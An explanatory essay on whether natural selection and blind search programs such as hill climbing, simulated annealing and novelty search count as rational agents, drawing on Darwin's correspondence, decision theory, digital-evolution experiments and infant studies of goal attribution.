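# Can evolution and other blind optimisers count as rational agents?

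## The objection and the terms it uses

Natural selection fits living things to their surroundings by making inherited differences that help their bearers reproduce more common over generations. Engineers have borrowed this method to write programs that repeatedly change a candidate design at random and keep each change that improves it. Neither process involves foresight, yet both produce things that look like the work of a clever designer, such as a falcon's eye or a short delivery route.

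Veit (2021) observes in *Agential thinking* that talk of agents is "positively rampant" in evolutionary biology. Biologists often extend it from organisms to natural selection itself. The objection is that someone who watches evolution a step at a time sees a string of accidents, most of them useless or harmful, and no reasoning anywhere, so the process can't be a rational agent, however good its results. Whether that follows depends heavily on what "step", "rational" and "agent" mean.

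### How natural selection works

Darwin used wolves as one example of natural selection. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They leave more cubs, which inherit the long legs, so the trait spreads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1978 summary of the process as three conditions: individuals differ (variation), offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). Natural selection is the resulting change in the population, and a variant's fitness is its expected number of offspring.

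A little algebra shows how mechanical this is. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, A and a, and every animal carries two copies. Let $p$ be the share of A in the population and $q = 1 - p$ the share of a. Write $w_D$, $w_H$ and $w_R$ for the fitness of animals with two, one and no copies of A. The share of A in the next generation is then

$$p' = \frac{w_D p^2 + w_H pq}{w_D p^2 + 2 w_H pq + w_R q^2}$$

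If A starts at 1% of the population and the three fitnesses are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, A rises to about 1.1% after one generation. The gain compounds, and after about fifty generations A makes up half the population. The formula uses only the present shares and fitnesses, and has no term for a future benefit or a plan. A does not always take over. If animals with one copy of each version do best, the population settles into a stable mixture and stops changing, although its members still differ in fitness.

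A single round like this only spreads a variant that already exists. In Darwin's account, an eye evolves from a light-sensitive patch over a great many rounds, each building on the result of the last.

### The trouble with the word "selection"

Darwin took the word "selection" from breeders, who improve their pigeons and cattle by choosing which ones to mate. A breeder is a rational agent, so readers looked for a similar agent in nature. In 1857, two years before *On the Origin of Species*, the Harvard botanist Asa Gray objected to Darwin's use of "natural Selection" as an agent. Darwin replied that he used the term much as a geologist uses "denudation", according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection*.

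Darwin defended the term "natural selection" in the third edition of the *Origin*, in 1861. He admitted that it was a misnomer if taken literally, but argued that chemists spoke of "elective affinities" although no acid elects the base it combines with, and that nobody complained when a writer described gravity as "ruling" the planets. In 1869 he changed "misnomer" to the blunter "false term", as the comparison of editions at Darwin Online shows.

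Darwin's analogies persuaded fewer people than he had hoped. In July 1866 Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, wrote to him in some exasperation. *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866* cites two new cases. A writer in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* had accused Darwin of something like blindness for not seeing that natural selection needs "the constant watching of an intelligent 'chooser'". According to a review Wallace had read, the French philosopher Paul Janet apparently also held that the process required thought and direction. Wallace blamed the term "natural selection" and Darwin's habit of personifying nature. He proposed Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" instead, because he thought nobody could suppose that the fittest need someone to choose them in order to survive. He thought "selection" was slightly inaccurate even as a metaphor, because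 the process is more a matter of eliminating the worst variants than of picking out special ones.

Darwin replied three days later, in *To A. R. Wallace 5 July 1866*. He liked Spencer's phrase and promised to use it, but complained that it "cannot be used as a substantive governing a verb". He also thought "natural selection" was too widely used at home and abroad to withdraw, and joked that whether it lasted would depend on the survival of the fittest. In the fifth edition of the *Origin*, he put both phrases in the heading of his fourth chapter. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest* recounts that Wallace crossed out "natural selection" in his own copy of the first edition and pencilled Spencer's phrase in the margin.

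In these letters the two men agreed that natural selection does not need anyone to do the choosing. Their critics argued that the results were too good to have come about without a mind. The modern objector starts instead from the absence of a mind in the steps, and concludes that the results, however good, are not the work of a rational agent.

Wallace had also pointed out that Darwin used "natural selection" in two senses, for the sorting of variants and for the change this produces. Darwin called the criticism "unanswerable", though he doubted that anyone else had noticed. The term is still ambiguous, since some philosophers use it for the sorting alone and others for the whole cycle of variation, inheritance and reproduction.

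### Optimisers and rational agents

A stochastic optimiser is a process that moves towards high values of some quantity in partly random steps. For example, a program might look for a short round trip through twenty towns. There are about 60 million billion possible trips, too many to list, so the program starts with any order of towns, swaps two at random, and measures the new trip. It keeps the new order if the trip is shorter and otherwise goes back to the old one, then tries another swap. The objective function is the rule that scores each candidate, and here it gives shorter trips higher scores. The variation is blind, meaning that a swap is not more likely to be tried because it would be useful.

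Programmers who want something closer to biology keep a population of candidates, let the high scorers multiply with small random changes, and call the score "fitness". Many scientists think the comparison with evolution holds, even though the programmers wrote their score themselves and nobody wrote one for the wolves. *Efficiency and Responsiveness in Evolution Model* treats evolution as a natural method of optimisation, with fitness as the quantity that increases, and models it as a system with a random component.

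Rational agents come from a different literature. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent is an entity, usually a person, that is capable of deliberation and action. Such an agent has beliefs about how likely various outcomes are, and preferences among those outcomes. The preferences have to hang together. Someone who would trade A for B and B for C, and would then pay to get from C back to A, ends up where she began with less money, and could go round again. If her preferences among gambles avoid this and meet a few further conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down in 1944, one can put numbers on them, called utilities. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

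$$EU = \sum_i p_i \, u(o_i)$$

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the slogan of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Suppose a traveller values a holiday in Cardiff at 1, one in Bangkok at 0.75 and one in Amsterdam at 0. A lottery ticket with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.8, so she should take it over a sure trip to Bangkok.

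The formal theory gives deliberation much less weight than the definition of "agent" does, and deliberation is the term that seems to rule out evolution. Under the theory, rational people need not calculate expected utility, or even have the concept. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* presents the rule of maximising expected utility as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, so people need only act as if they followed it. A defender of evolution will ask why that is enough for a traveller but not for a population of wolves.

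One reply is that optimising and being rational are different things even in people. Economists usually model a rational person as someone whose choices maximise an objective function, which makes her look much like the route-finding program. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, argues that a person who optimises is not always rational. Finding the best option takes effort, so she must decide how much effort to spend on it. Making that decision also takes effort, and the regress has no obvious end. He concludes that it is sometimes positively irrational to optimise. The regress is a problem for someone who has to work out what to do, and natural selection doesn't work anything out, so the argument doesn't show that evolution is irrational. It does mean that proving that evolution optimises would not be enough to prove that it is rational.

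### The argument, step by step

In numbered form the objection looks like this. The wording is a reconstruction, since people mostly make the point in passing.

1. A system is a rational agent only if a competent observer who knows its goal and its information would judge its steps rational.
2. A competent observer would not judge the steps of blind search rational.
3. So blind search is not a rational agent.
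4. Yet blind search reaches goals reliably.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. Line 4 doesn't contradict any of them, but it is included because reliable success is normally a reason to suspect that a rational agent is at work, and anyone who accepts line 3 has to explain why it isn't a reason here.

The closest written argument to this objection is in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (2014), a manuscript by the philosopher Christopher von Bülow. He says that he can't see anything in natural selection that would merit the title of rational agent, but his reason differs slightly from the objector's. We explain a driver's braking by his desire not to crash and his belief that there is something in the road. Von Bülow argues that beliefs add nothing to the explanation of what "Mother Nature" does. She simply does what she "desires", which is to favour whatever reproduces well. This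 argument doesn't depend on an observer or on judging single steps.

Line 1 requires the observer to know the system's goal and information because the same action can look rational or irrational depending on what the observer knows. In *On Judging Rationality*, Hoerig (1980) imagines a man, John, who chops off his right index finger. This looks insane until we learn that he is trying to avoid the draft, and insane again when we learn that his country executes draft avoiders. Hoerig draws a stronger conclusion than line 1 allows for, which is that we should avoid judging isolated actions at all, because their rationality depends so much on the plan behind them. If he is right, an observer who judges a system one step at a time will judge it badly.

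The word "step" is also ambiguous. It can mean a trial, which is any variant the process tries, or an accepted change, which is a variant it keeps. Suppose the route-finding program tries 1,000 exchanges and keeps 40. An observer who watches all the trials sees 960 failures and no sign that the program learns to avoid them. If she watches only the accepted changes in the same run, she sees the trip get shorter 40 times in a row. Line 2 is easy to believe if "step" means a trial, but much harder to believe if it means an accepted change, because the program measured both trips each time and kept the shorter one.

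So the argument has to use "step" in the same sense throughout. If line 1 is about accepted changes and line 2 is about trials, line 3 doesn't follow. If both are about trials, line 1 is rather demanding. A woman who has forgotten which of twenty keys opens her door will try several wrong ones, and nobody thinks her irrational.

In nature, the distinction between trials and accepted changes is blurrier. A trial is any new heritable variant, such as one that gives a cub slightly longer legs, but nothing accepts it at a single moment. It spreads over many generations or disappears. Luck also affects the outcome, since the long-legged cub may fall into a ravine before it breeds, and a mildly harmful variant may spread by chance in a small population. Evolution's accepted changes are therefore a less impressive series than the program's.

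Darwin insisted on a version of this distinction. Some readers of the *Origin* thought that natural selection causes variation, and he answered that it only preserves useful variations that happen to occur. He and Wallace disagreed about how often such variations occur. Wallace believed that every part of every species is always varying, so that favourable variants are "always ready when wanted". Darwin thought this was too strong. He wrote that if everything varied all the time, we would not see different species reach the same end by such different means.

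### Four ways to respond

One way to resist the conclusion is to reject the observer's test in line 1. In the forum thread *Define Rationality*, one contributor distinguishes definitions that treat rationality as a good quality of a step in someone's decision-making from those that treat it as the efficiency of a black box, whatever goes on inside. The contributor thinks the first kind is hard to use because it presupposes a model of how the agent thinks, and places the biologist's notion of fitness in the second kind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, also leaves the inner steps aside. This approach risks counting too many things as rational agents. Von Bülow notes that one could say an oxygen atom is eager to complete its electron shell and therefore grabs two hydrogen atoms.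 The prediction is correct, but the talk of eagerness adds almost nothing to the chemistry. Anyone who rejects the test in line 1 therefore needs another way to exclude oxygen atoms.

One could also keep the test and argue that the steps pass it. The obvious argument relies on the accepted changes. When the better reproducers become more common, the population is arguably responding to evidence about what works. This is more promising than it may sound, but it is unclear who has the evidence. The route-finding program stores two lengths and compares them, but nothing in the forest, including the wolves, holds a record of how long-legged and short-legged wolves have fared.

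Or one can accept the conclusion and call evolution an optimiser but not an agent. Lines 3 and 4 are then consistent, and Mongin's distinction between optimising and being rational lends this position some support. Von Bülow's view is close to this. He proposes a "selection stance" for natural selection and similar processes, a way of understanding them that credits them with less sophistication than we credit to an artefact, let alone a person. Anyone who takes this position needs to explain what an agent has that a mere optimiser lacks. Veit defines agential thinking as modelling something as "making a choice in order to achieve a goal", which suggests that the difference is choice. The philosopher Samir Okasha separates treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one, and a person could easily regard a wolf as an agent without regarding the process that shaped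 it as one.

Finally, one can deny line 4, at least for evolution, by arguing that evolution has no goal. The observer in line 1 would then have nothing to judge the steps against. Von Bülow asks what single goal could make it rational to improve both a predator's skill at catching its prey and the prey's skill at escaping. He thinks the question is less hopeless for a single population, where reproductive success is at least a candidate. But this reply does not apply to the route-finding program, because its programmer gave it an objective function. The program reliably finds short routes, and its trials are as blind as mutations.

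## How blind search reaches a target

The route-finding program tries swaps without any information about which ones will help, yet it nearly always finds a short trip because it keeps the swaps that work. In a 1960 paper on creative thought, the psychologist Donald Campbell named this combination "blind variation and selective retention". He believed that people arrive at new ideas in much the same way, by producing many that they don't yet know are good and keeping the few that pass a test.

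### What "blind" means

Campbell never defined "blind" precisely. According to Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Campbell gave examples and a few criteria, and much later tried to replace the word with "unjustified", which didn't catch on. He did not require the variations to be random. Simonton, a psychologist and a leading developer of the theory, once equated "blind" with "random" himself, but now thinks he was wrong to.

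Simonton's own definition of blindness depends on how much a person knows about an idea's usefulness before trying it. Let $v$ stand for this knowledge, from 0 for ignorance to 1 for full expertise. The closer $v$ is to 0, the blinder the idea. A mathematician who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula has a $v$ of 1. When James Watson was working out how the bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four combinations had to fit but not which one, so $v$ was about a quarter for each. A lucky guess is still blind, because the guesser didn't know that it would work.

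This definition needs somebody who can be knowledgeable or ignorant, and evolution has nobody like that. For evolution we can talk about chances instead. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, an essay that builds on Campbell, describes variation that is not blind as variation constrained so that it is more likely to satisfy selection. Turning this round gives the definition already used for the route-finding program's swaps, which works for wolves as well as for people:

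$$\Pr(\text{variant arises} \mid \text{useful}) = \Pr(\text{variant arises} \mid \text{not useful})$$

Blind variants don't have to be equally likely. Some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others, but the variation is still blind as long as the rates don't go up where a change would help. A blind search can also be orderly rather than random, as when someone tries the keys on a ring one after another.

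### Twenty bits

Suppose the target is one particular string of 20 bits, each a 0 or a 1. There are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 such strings, so guessing whole strings at random takes 1,048,576 tries on average. Guessing without repeats still takes more than half a million on average.

Now take a program that starts from a string with 10 wrong bits, which is what tossing a coin for each bit would give on average. It flips one randomly chosen bit, counts the correct bits before and after, and undoes the flip if the count has gone down. When $k$ bits are wrong, a flip has a $k/20$ chance of correcting one of them, so the next correction takes $20/k$ trials on average. The first takes two trials and the last takes twenty. The average total is

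$$20\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{10}\right) \approx 59$$

The program accepts 10 of these trials and rejects about 49. Its variation is blind because it picks each position with probability 1/20, whether the bit there is right or wrong.

At the start, half of the program's flips are improvements, but when only one bit is left to correct, 19 out of 20 flips introduce an error. An observer who judged the program by its trials would therefore conclude that it was getting worse as it approached the target.

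The program avoids a million tries because a corrected bit stays corrected. The guesser who gets 19 bits right and one wrong throws all 19 away and starts again. Her test doesn't let her distinguish a near miss from a string with every bit wrong. If the program also gave a score only to the complete string, all other strings would tie, so it would never undo a flip and would keep flipping bits at random for about a million trials. The method therefore depends on both a score that gives credit for partial success and a rule that preserves it.

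The advantage grows quickly with the length of the string. With 40 bits, 20 of them wrong, the program needs about 144 trials and the guesser more than a trillion. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant based a formal model of evolution on this kind of difference. *Evolving a Vector Space with any Generating Set* (Nock and Nielsen, 2017) explains that a class of targets counts as evolvable in this model only if random mutation guided by selection very probably gets as close as desired to the best solution in polynomial time. This means the time can grow like $n^2$ or $n^3$ with the size and precision of the task, but not like $2^n$. The time limit matters because even random guessing gets there eventually.

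Lack of memory, rather than blindness, accounts for about 40 of the 49 rejected trials. A program that went along the string from left to right, flipping each bit once and undoing the flips that made things worse, would finish in at most 20 trials. It would be just as blind, because it would have no advance information about which bits were wrong. The only difference is that it would never test the same position twice.

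The example is also easy for blind search because each bit helps or hurts regardless of the others. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes a search without this advantage. The candidates are rules for repeatedly recolouring a row of cells, and a rule's score is the number of rounds before its pattern dies out. The program changes one entry of the rule at a time and keeps the change if the pattern still dies out eventually and lasts at least as long as before. The score tends to stay level for a long time and then jump. Changes that don't affect the score are essential, because several of them can add up to a large change that raises the score.

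The route is often much longer than necessary. One run used 169 mutations to reach a pattern that nine well-chosen ones would have produced. The program could never reach two other patterns from its starting point, because every path to them passed through a rule it would have rejected.

### Accepting worse states

A local optimum is a candidate that every small change makes worse, although better candidates exist further away. A program that undoes all harmful changes will never leave it.

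Simulated annealing, a method that Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 1983, sometimes lets such a program out. The name comes from the slow cooling of hot metal. The program accepts every improvement, and it accepts a change that is worse by an amount $\Delta$ with probability

$$\exp(-\Delta/T)$$

where $T$, the "temperature", is a number that the programmer sets high at first and gradually lowers. Suppose a swap would make the route 5 km longer. If $T$ is 50 km, the program accepts the swap 90% of the time. At 5 km it accepts 37% of the time, and at 0.5 km only about once in 22,000 tries. At any given temperature it is also much more tolerant of small losses than of large ones. With $T$ at 5 km, a swap that adds 50 km has the same 1-in-22,000 chance.

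Two bits are enough to show why the programmer lowers the temperature instead of leaving it alone. Let the string 00 score 2 points, 11 score 3 points, and the mixed strings 01 and 10 only 1 point each. A program that starts at 00 and flips one bit at a time can't improve without first getting worse, so the rule from the last example leaves it at 00 forever. With annealing, these are the average numbers of trials it takes to get across and, later, to fall back:

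| Temperature | From 00 to 11 | From 11 back to 00 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 111 | about 6,000 |
| 0.1 | about 44,000 | about 970 million |

At a high temperature, the program finds the better string quickly but soon loses it. At a low temperature, it would keep the better string almost indefinitely but might never find it. Starting at a high temperature and gradually lowering it lets the program find the string quickly, as in the first row, and then keep it, as in the last.

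Biologists use the same picture. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* compares the fitness of different genotypes to the energy landscape of a physical system such as a glass, with isolated peaks separated by valleys. In its basic example, two genes can each mutate, and either mutation alone lowers fitness, but both together do not. In natural populations, chance plays a role similar to that of temperature, because a slightly harmful mutation can persist for a while by luck.

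Lehman and Stanley (2011) point out in *Abandoning Objectives* that annealing too can fail if local optima are everywhere. Annealing also complicates the distinction between trials and accepted changes. The route-finding program accepted only improvements, whereas an annealing program accepts some changes that it has measured as worse. Whether such a random step can be justified is a separate question from whether it works.

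### How slowly a good mutation spreads

The 20-bit program never loses an improvement once it has found one. Natural selection loses most of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), meant to stop people from overpraising evolution, collects the arithmetic on how mutations spread. A mutation that gives its carriers 1.03 times as many offspring as everyone else has a large advantage as mutations go. In the standard approximation, its chance of spreading through the whole population is $2s$, where $s$ is the advantage. Here $s$ is 0.03, so the chance is 6%. Otherwise the mutation disappears. It is most likely to be lost at the beginning, when it has a single carrier. If numbers of offspring vary at random around an average of 1.03 (a Poisson distribution), that carrier has a 36% chance of leaving none.

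For the time a successful mutation takes, Yudkowsky uses the formula

$$\text{generations} = \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

with $N$ for the size of the population. He assumes a population of 100,000, which gives $2 \times 11.51 / 0.03$, or 768 generations. The formula is easy to reconstruct. The mutation starts with odds of roughly 1 to $N$ against the older version and has to reach roughly $N$ to 1, so its odds must grow by a factor of $N^2$. They grow by only 3% per generation.

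Yudkowsky's sources are a 1927 paper by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and a textbook, Graur and Li's *Fundamentals of Molecular Evolution*. For humans and other animals that carry two copies of each gene, population geneticists usually put $2N$ inside the logarithm, which raises the answer to about 814 generations. Population size has little effect on the result. With half a million individuals, Yudkowsky's version gives 875 generations.

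A successful mutation can take even longer to appear than to spread. Yudkowsky considers a population of a million with a copying error rate of one in a hundred million per base per generation, so a particular mutation appears about once in a hundred generations. Since it fails to spread 94% of the time, the first to succeed arrives after about 1,700 generations on average, and takes another 900 or so to spread.

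Adaptations with several interdependent parts evolve even more slowly. Suppose a mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that already have A. While only 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. In practice, B is unlikely to spread until A is common. A human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because she can make one part knowing that she will add another.

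These figures are for one mutation at a time, but many mutations can spread through a population at once if they don't depend on each other. Generation length also matters, since 768 generations take about 19,000 years in people, at 25 years each, but only about eleven days in bacteria that divide every 20 minutes. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that random changes might be a sensible way to plan after all, if each round of testing took few enough resources.

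### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

A computer can record every mutation on the way to a complex feature, which fossils don't. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, studied populations of small programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs, each with 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing. The programs competed for processing time, and a program got more of it by performing any of nine logical operations. The most difficult operation, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and marks the places where they agree. Performing it multiplied a program's processing time by 32, while the easiest operations doubled it.

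When all nine operations earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. In another 50 populations, only EQU was rewarded and none evolved it, although they tested more variants on average (about 21 million against 12 million). This is what we would expect from the 20-bit example when the score gives no credit for partial success. But no particular simpler operation was essential. The researchers removed the rewards for one or two of them in every possible combination, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

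The computer also kept the full ancestry of every program. In the population the researchers examined most closely, the first program to perform EQU was 111 steps from the original ancestor. A step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent, so the count includes only accepted changes, not rejected trials. Of these changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

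Most of the 18 harmful mutations were minor, but two cut fitness by more than half. One of these knocked out a simple operation called NAND. Only two programs had the exact instructions that this mutation produced, but their descendants inherited it and eventually took over the population. The next change in the lineage produced EQU. To test whether that was a coincidence, the researchers took the first program that could perform EQU and reversed the harmful mutation. The program could no longer perform EQU. The researchers repeated the test across the 23 successful populations. In five of them, the mutation immediately before EQU had been harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

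These results weaken the objection in one way, because they show that blind variation can build something that needs dozens of instructions to work together, without any foresight. But they also support it, because they make the accepted changes look less like a series of sensible decisions. The mutation that destroyed NAND was a bad change by every measure available at the time, and it became valuable only because of a later accident.

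Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, were less surprised by the harmful mutations than Lenski's team. In a population of only 3,600, some harmful mutations will spread by luck. The programs also reproduced without sex, so that a harmful mutation could stay attached to a beneficial one and spread with it. Above all, the programs mutated very often. A mutation that lowers fitness by $s$ lasts for about $1/s$ generations, and the second mutation has to occur within that time. If the two mutations arise at rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, successful pairs accumulate at a rate of about

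$$\frac{\mu_1 \mu_2}{s}$$

compared with $\mu_1$ for single favourable mutations. With the simulation's error rate of 0.0025 and a first mutation that halves fitness, the pair is about 200 times rarer than a single mutation. With the error rate that Yudkowsky used, it is 50 million times rarer. Barton and Zuidema conclude that such pairs would be unlikely in most real organisms, although they mention biological exceptions. In some RNA molecules, for instance, one base changes against selection and its partner soon changes to match.

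*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* argues that a beneficial mutation in this software typically multiplies fitness by between 2 and 32, and that effects this large are extremely rare in nature. The researchers' own list of rewards confirms that the effects are large, which makes the experiment a poor guide to how fast complex features evolve. Their size weakens the comparison between the two sets of 50 populations much less, since EQU carried the same large reward in both.

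Later work supports the idea that harmful mutations can act as stepping stones, at least in simulations. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) compared ordinary populations of such programs with populations in which they disallowed harmful mutations. The ordinary populations reached higher fitness. In a less technical account of the work, Covert stresses that harmful mutations that turn out to be useful are extremely rare and that nobody can predict which ones they will be.

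*From Bad to Good* reports something similar in simulated populations of 1,000 RNA molecules. Nearly a third of the mutations in the successful lineage were harmful when they arose, and more than half of those later became neutral or beneficial. These populations were also small and asexual, so Barton and Zuidema's doubts apply here. Simulations like these don't settle how much such stepping stones matter in large sexual populations with few mutations.

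### Searching without looking for the goal

Rewarding partial progress can lead a search away from the solution, and researchers call problems where this happens deceptive. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. You have to push your fingers further in to get out, but a score based on how far apart your fingers are would reward pulling.

Their response was novelty search, which drops the goal from the score. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze. In the ordinary version, a controller scored more the closer its robot ended up to the goal. The maze had dead ends close to the goal, so the robots that scored best got stuck in them, and a robot that set off along the correct but longer route scored badly. In the novelty version, a controller scored more the further its robot ended up from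 other robots' final positions.

Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search reached the goal in far fewer trials than the ordinary version. In the harder of their two mazes, it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while the ordinary version succeeded in only 3. Once many robots have ended up in the same dead end, novelty search no longer rewards ending up there, so it spreads to other parts of the maze. Because a walled maze has a limited number of parts, the search is likely to reach the one that contains the goal.

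That explanation also points to the method's main weakness. It needs the number of different things to try to be small. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011), Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez tested novelty search on a task with a much larger range of possible solutions. Selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for success, though combining the two helped. Lehman and Stanley had written that the method was not a panacea.

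The experimenters also built their knowledge of the task into the search, even though the score left out the goal. They counted two robots as different if they finished in different places, which is very helpful when the task is to finish in a particular place. If they had compared the robots by, say, the number of left turns, the search would have been much less likely to cover the maze.

### Traders without a strategy

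The search in the maze succeeds because of its rule for keeping candidates, though one might have expected it to need a clever robot. The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder reported a similar result for markets in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). Each buyer in their experiment had a private value for the good, each seller had a private cost, and both called out prices until a bid met an offer. The traders were business students in some markets and, in others, computer programs that named random prices without memory, strategy or any attempt to make a profit.

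Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains from trade that a market achieved. Some of the random traders could not trade at a loss, so buyers never bid more than the good was worth to them and sellers never asked for less than it cost them. Markets with these traders achieved nearly 99% of the possible gains on average, about as much as markets with students. Without the ban on losses, random traders did much worse.

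Suppose a buyer values the good at 100 and a seller can supply it for 60. Under the ban, any trade between them creates a gain of 40, whatever the price. Possible gains can be lost only when the wrong people trade or a worthwhile trade doesn't happen. High-value buyers are more likely to make high bids and low-cost sellers to make low offers, so the auction rules tend to match the right people even though nobody is trying to.

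The result has attracted two main criticisms. The first is that prices in such markets approach the level predicted by economic theory only under particular conditions of supply and demand. *Zero is Not Enough* (Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten, 1997) argues that in other conditions the average price ends up well away from that level, so traders need at least a little ability to adapt. This criticism limits the result without overturning it, because efficiency can remain high even when prices are wrong.

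Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat object in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (2007) that the ban on losses is itself a requirement of individual rationality. A trader that never accepts a bad deal does part of what economists expect of a rational person, even if the rest of its behaviour is random. That seems right, and a blind searcher that rejects harmful changes also behaves sensibly in one respect. We can attribute this behaviour to the searcher or to the rules it operates under. The experiment can't settle which description is correct, because the programs behave the same way under both.

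### A circuit that was hard to explain

Unlike the results in the bit string and maze examples, some products of blind search are hard to understand. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes how Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit could use only 100 of the chip's cells and had no clock, which an engineer would normally use to measure time in such a task. After a few thousand generations of random changes and selection, with candidate circuits tested on the physical chip, it separated the tones almost perfectly.

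For some time, Thompson could not explain how the circuit worked or find any reasoning in its design, even though he was an expert, had the finished circuit in front of him and knew exactly what it was for. Some cells had no visible connection to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he disabled them. Selection had apparently produced a circuit that relied on physical quirks of that particular chip, which a designer would have tried to avoid. As a result, the circuit worked less well on another part of the chip and was sensitive to temperature. Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained much of its behaviour through measurement and simulation.

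## When an observer calls behaviour rational

Line 1 of the objection requires a rational agent's steps to look rational to a competent observer who knows its goal and its information. It relies on judgements like Thompson's when he could find no reasoning in his circuit. People sometimes judge this way, but they also recognise agents in other ways, which can give a different answer about the same system.

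### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing, such as a chess computer, will do. From the physical stance, we work out its next state from its wiring, its voltages and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the physics and assume that it does what its program is supposed to do. From the intentional stance, we ignore the program as well and treat the computer as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation (where the pieces stand and how they move), and what it ought to want, given its purpose (to win). Then we predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires in light of those beliefs. If only one move saves its queen, we can predict that move without knowing any electronics.

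In this procedure, the observer starts by assuming that the player is rational, rather than judging each move as sensible or foolish and inferring his rationality from that. She then judges the assumption by whether it predicts his moves better than physics or design would, or equally well with less work. This test allows far more odd steps than the one in line 1, because a player who sometimes blunders is still far easier to predict from his wish to win than from the state of his neurons.

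Some things fail the test. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but they would then have to explain why it wants to follow a parabola, which Newton's laws give directly. A thermostat is a borderline case. "If it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally short and predict its behaviour about equally well, so taking the intentional stance makes little difference. Dennett was willing to take the stance even towards natural selection, which he called Mother Nature.

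### What infants expect of a moving circle

Psychologists have found that people start looking for goals very early in life, and that they do so using something like the test in line 1. The best-known experiment, by Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), uses the fact that infants look longer at things they don't expect.

The researchers showed one-year-olds a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a large circle, and repeated it until the infants lost interest. Then they removed the block and showed two new cartoons. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight across. The infants looked significantly longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. The straight path was new, but it didn't revive their interest.

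In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, György Gergely explains this with a "principle of rational action". He proposes that infants expect an action to reach its goal by the most efficient means available. That means jumping when the block is in the way and moving in a straight line when it isn't. In the control condition, other infants saw the same jump in the first cartoon, but the block stood behind the small circle, where it obstructed nothing. These infants then looked equally long at both test cartoons, which supports his proposal.

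The control condition is especially interesting for thinking about evolution. The small circle reached the large one every time there too, by the same jump, but the infants formed no expectation about what it would do next. Reliable success wasn't enough for them to see a goal unless the route also made sense.

*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports the same pattern at nine months, and another experiment in which one-year-olds worked out a goal they never saw achieved. A big ball followed a small one. The small ball went through a gap that was too narrow for the big one, which went round, and both left the screen. When the researchers widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour. When the researchers instead showed that the small ball had stopped off screen, the infants looked longer if the big ball rolled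 past it than if it stopped alongside. They seem to have inferred that the big ball was chasing the small one.

Infants may even care more about whether an action is efficient than whether it is anatomically possible. The review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes a study in which infants of 6 to 8 months saw a hand reach for an object. They looked longer when the hand needlessly moved other things out of the way than when the arm bent around an obstacle in a way no real arm can. The review also cites evidence that infants of 7 to 12 months may not see a goal in an inefficient action.

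A related study has held up less well. In it, an adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Fourteen-month-olds mostly copied her if her hands were free, but not if she was using them to hold a blanket round her shoulders. Gergely and his co-workers took this to mean that the infants had considered whether she needed to use her head. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) found that they could reverse the result by changing how eye-catching the surroundings were, and concluded that the infants had been distracted. That is a good reason to doubt the lamp study, but distraction doesn't explain the results with the jumping circle, where infants responded differently to the same two test cartoons depending on what they had seen before.

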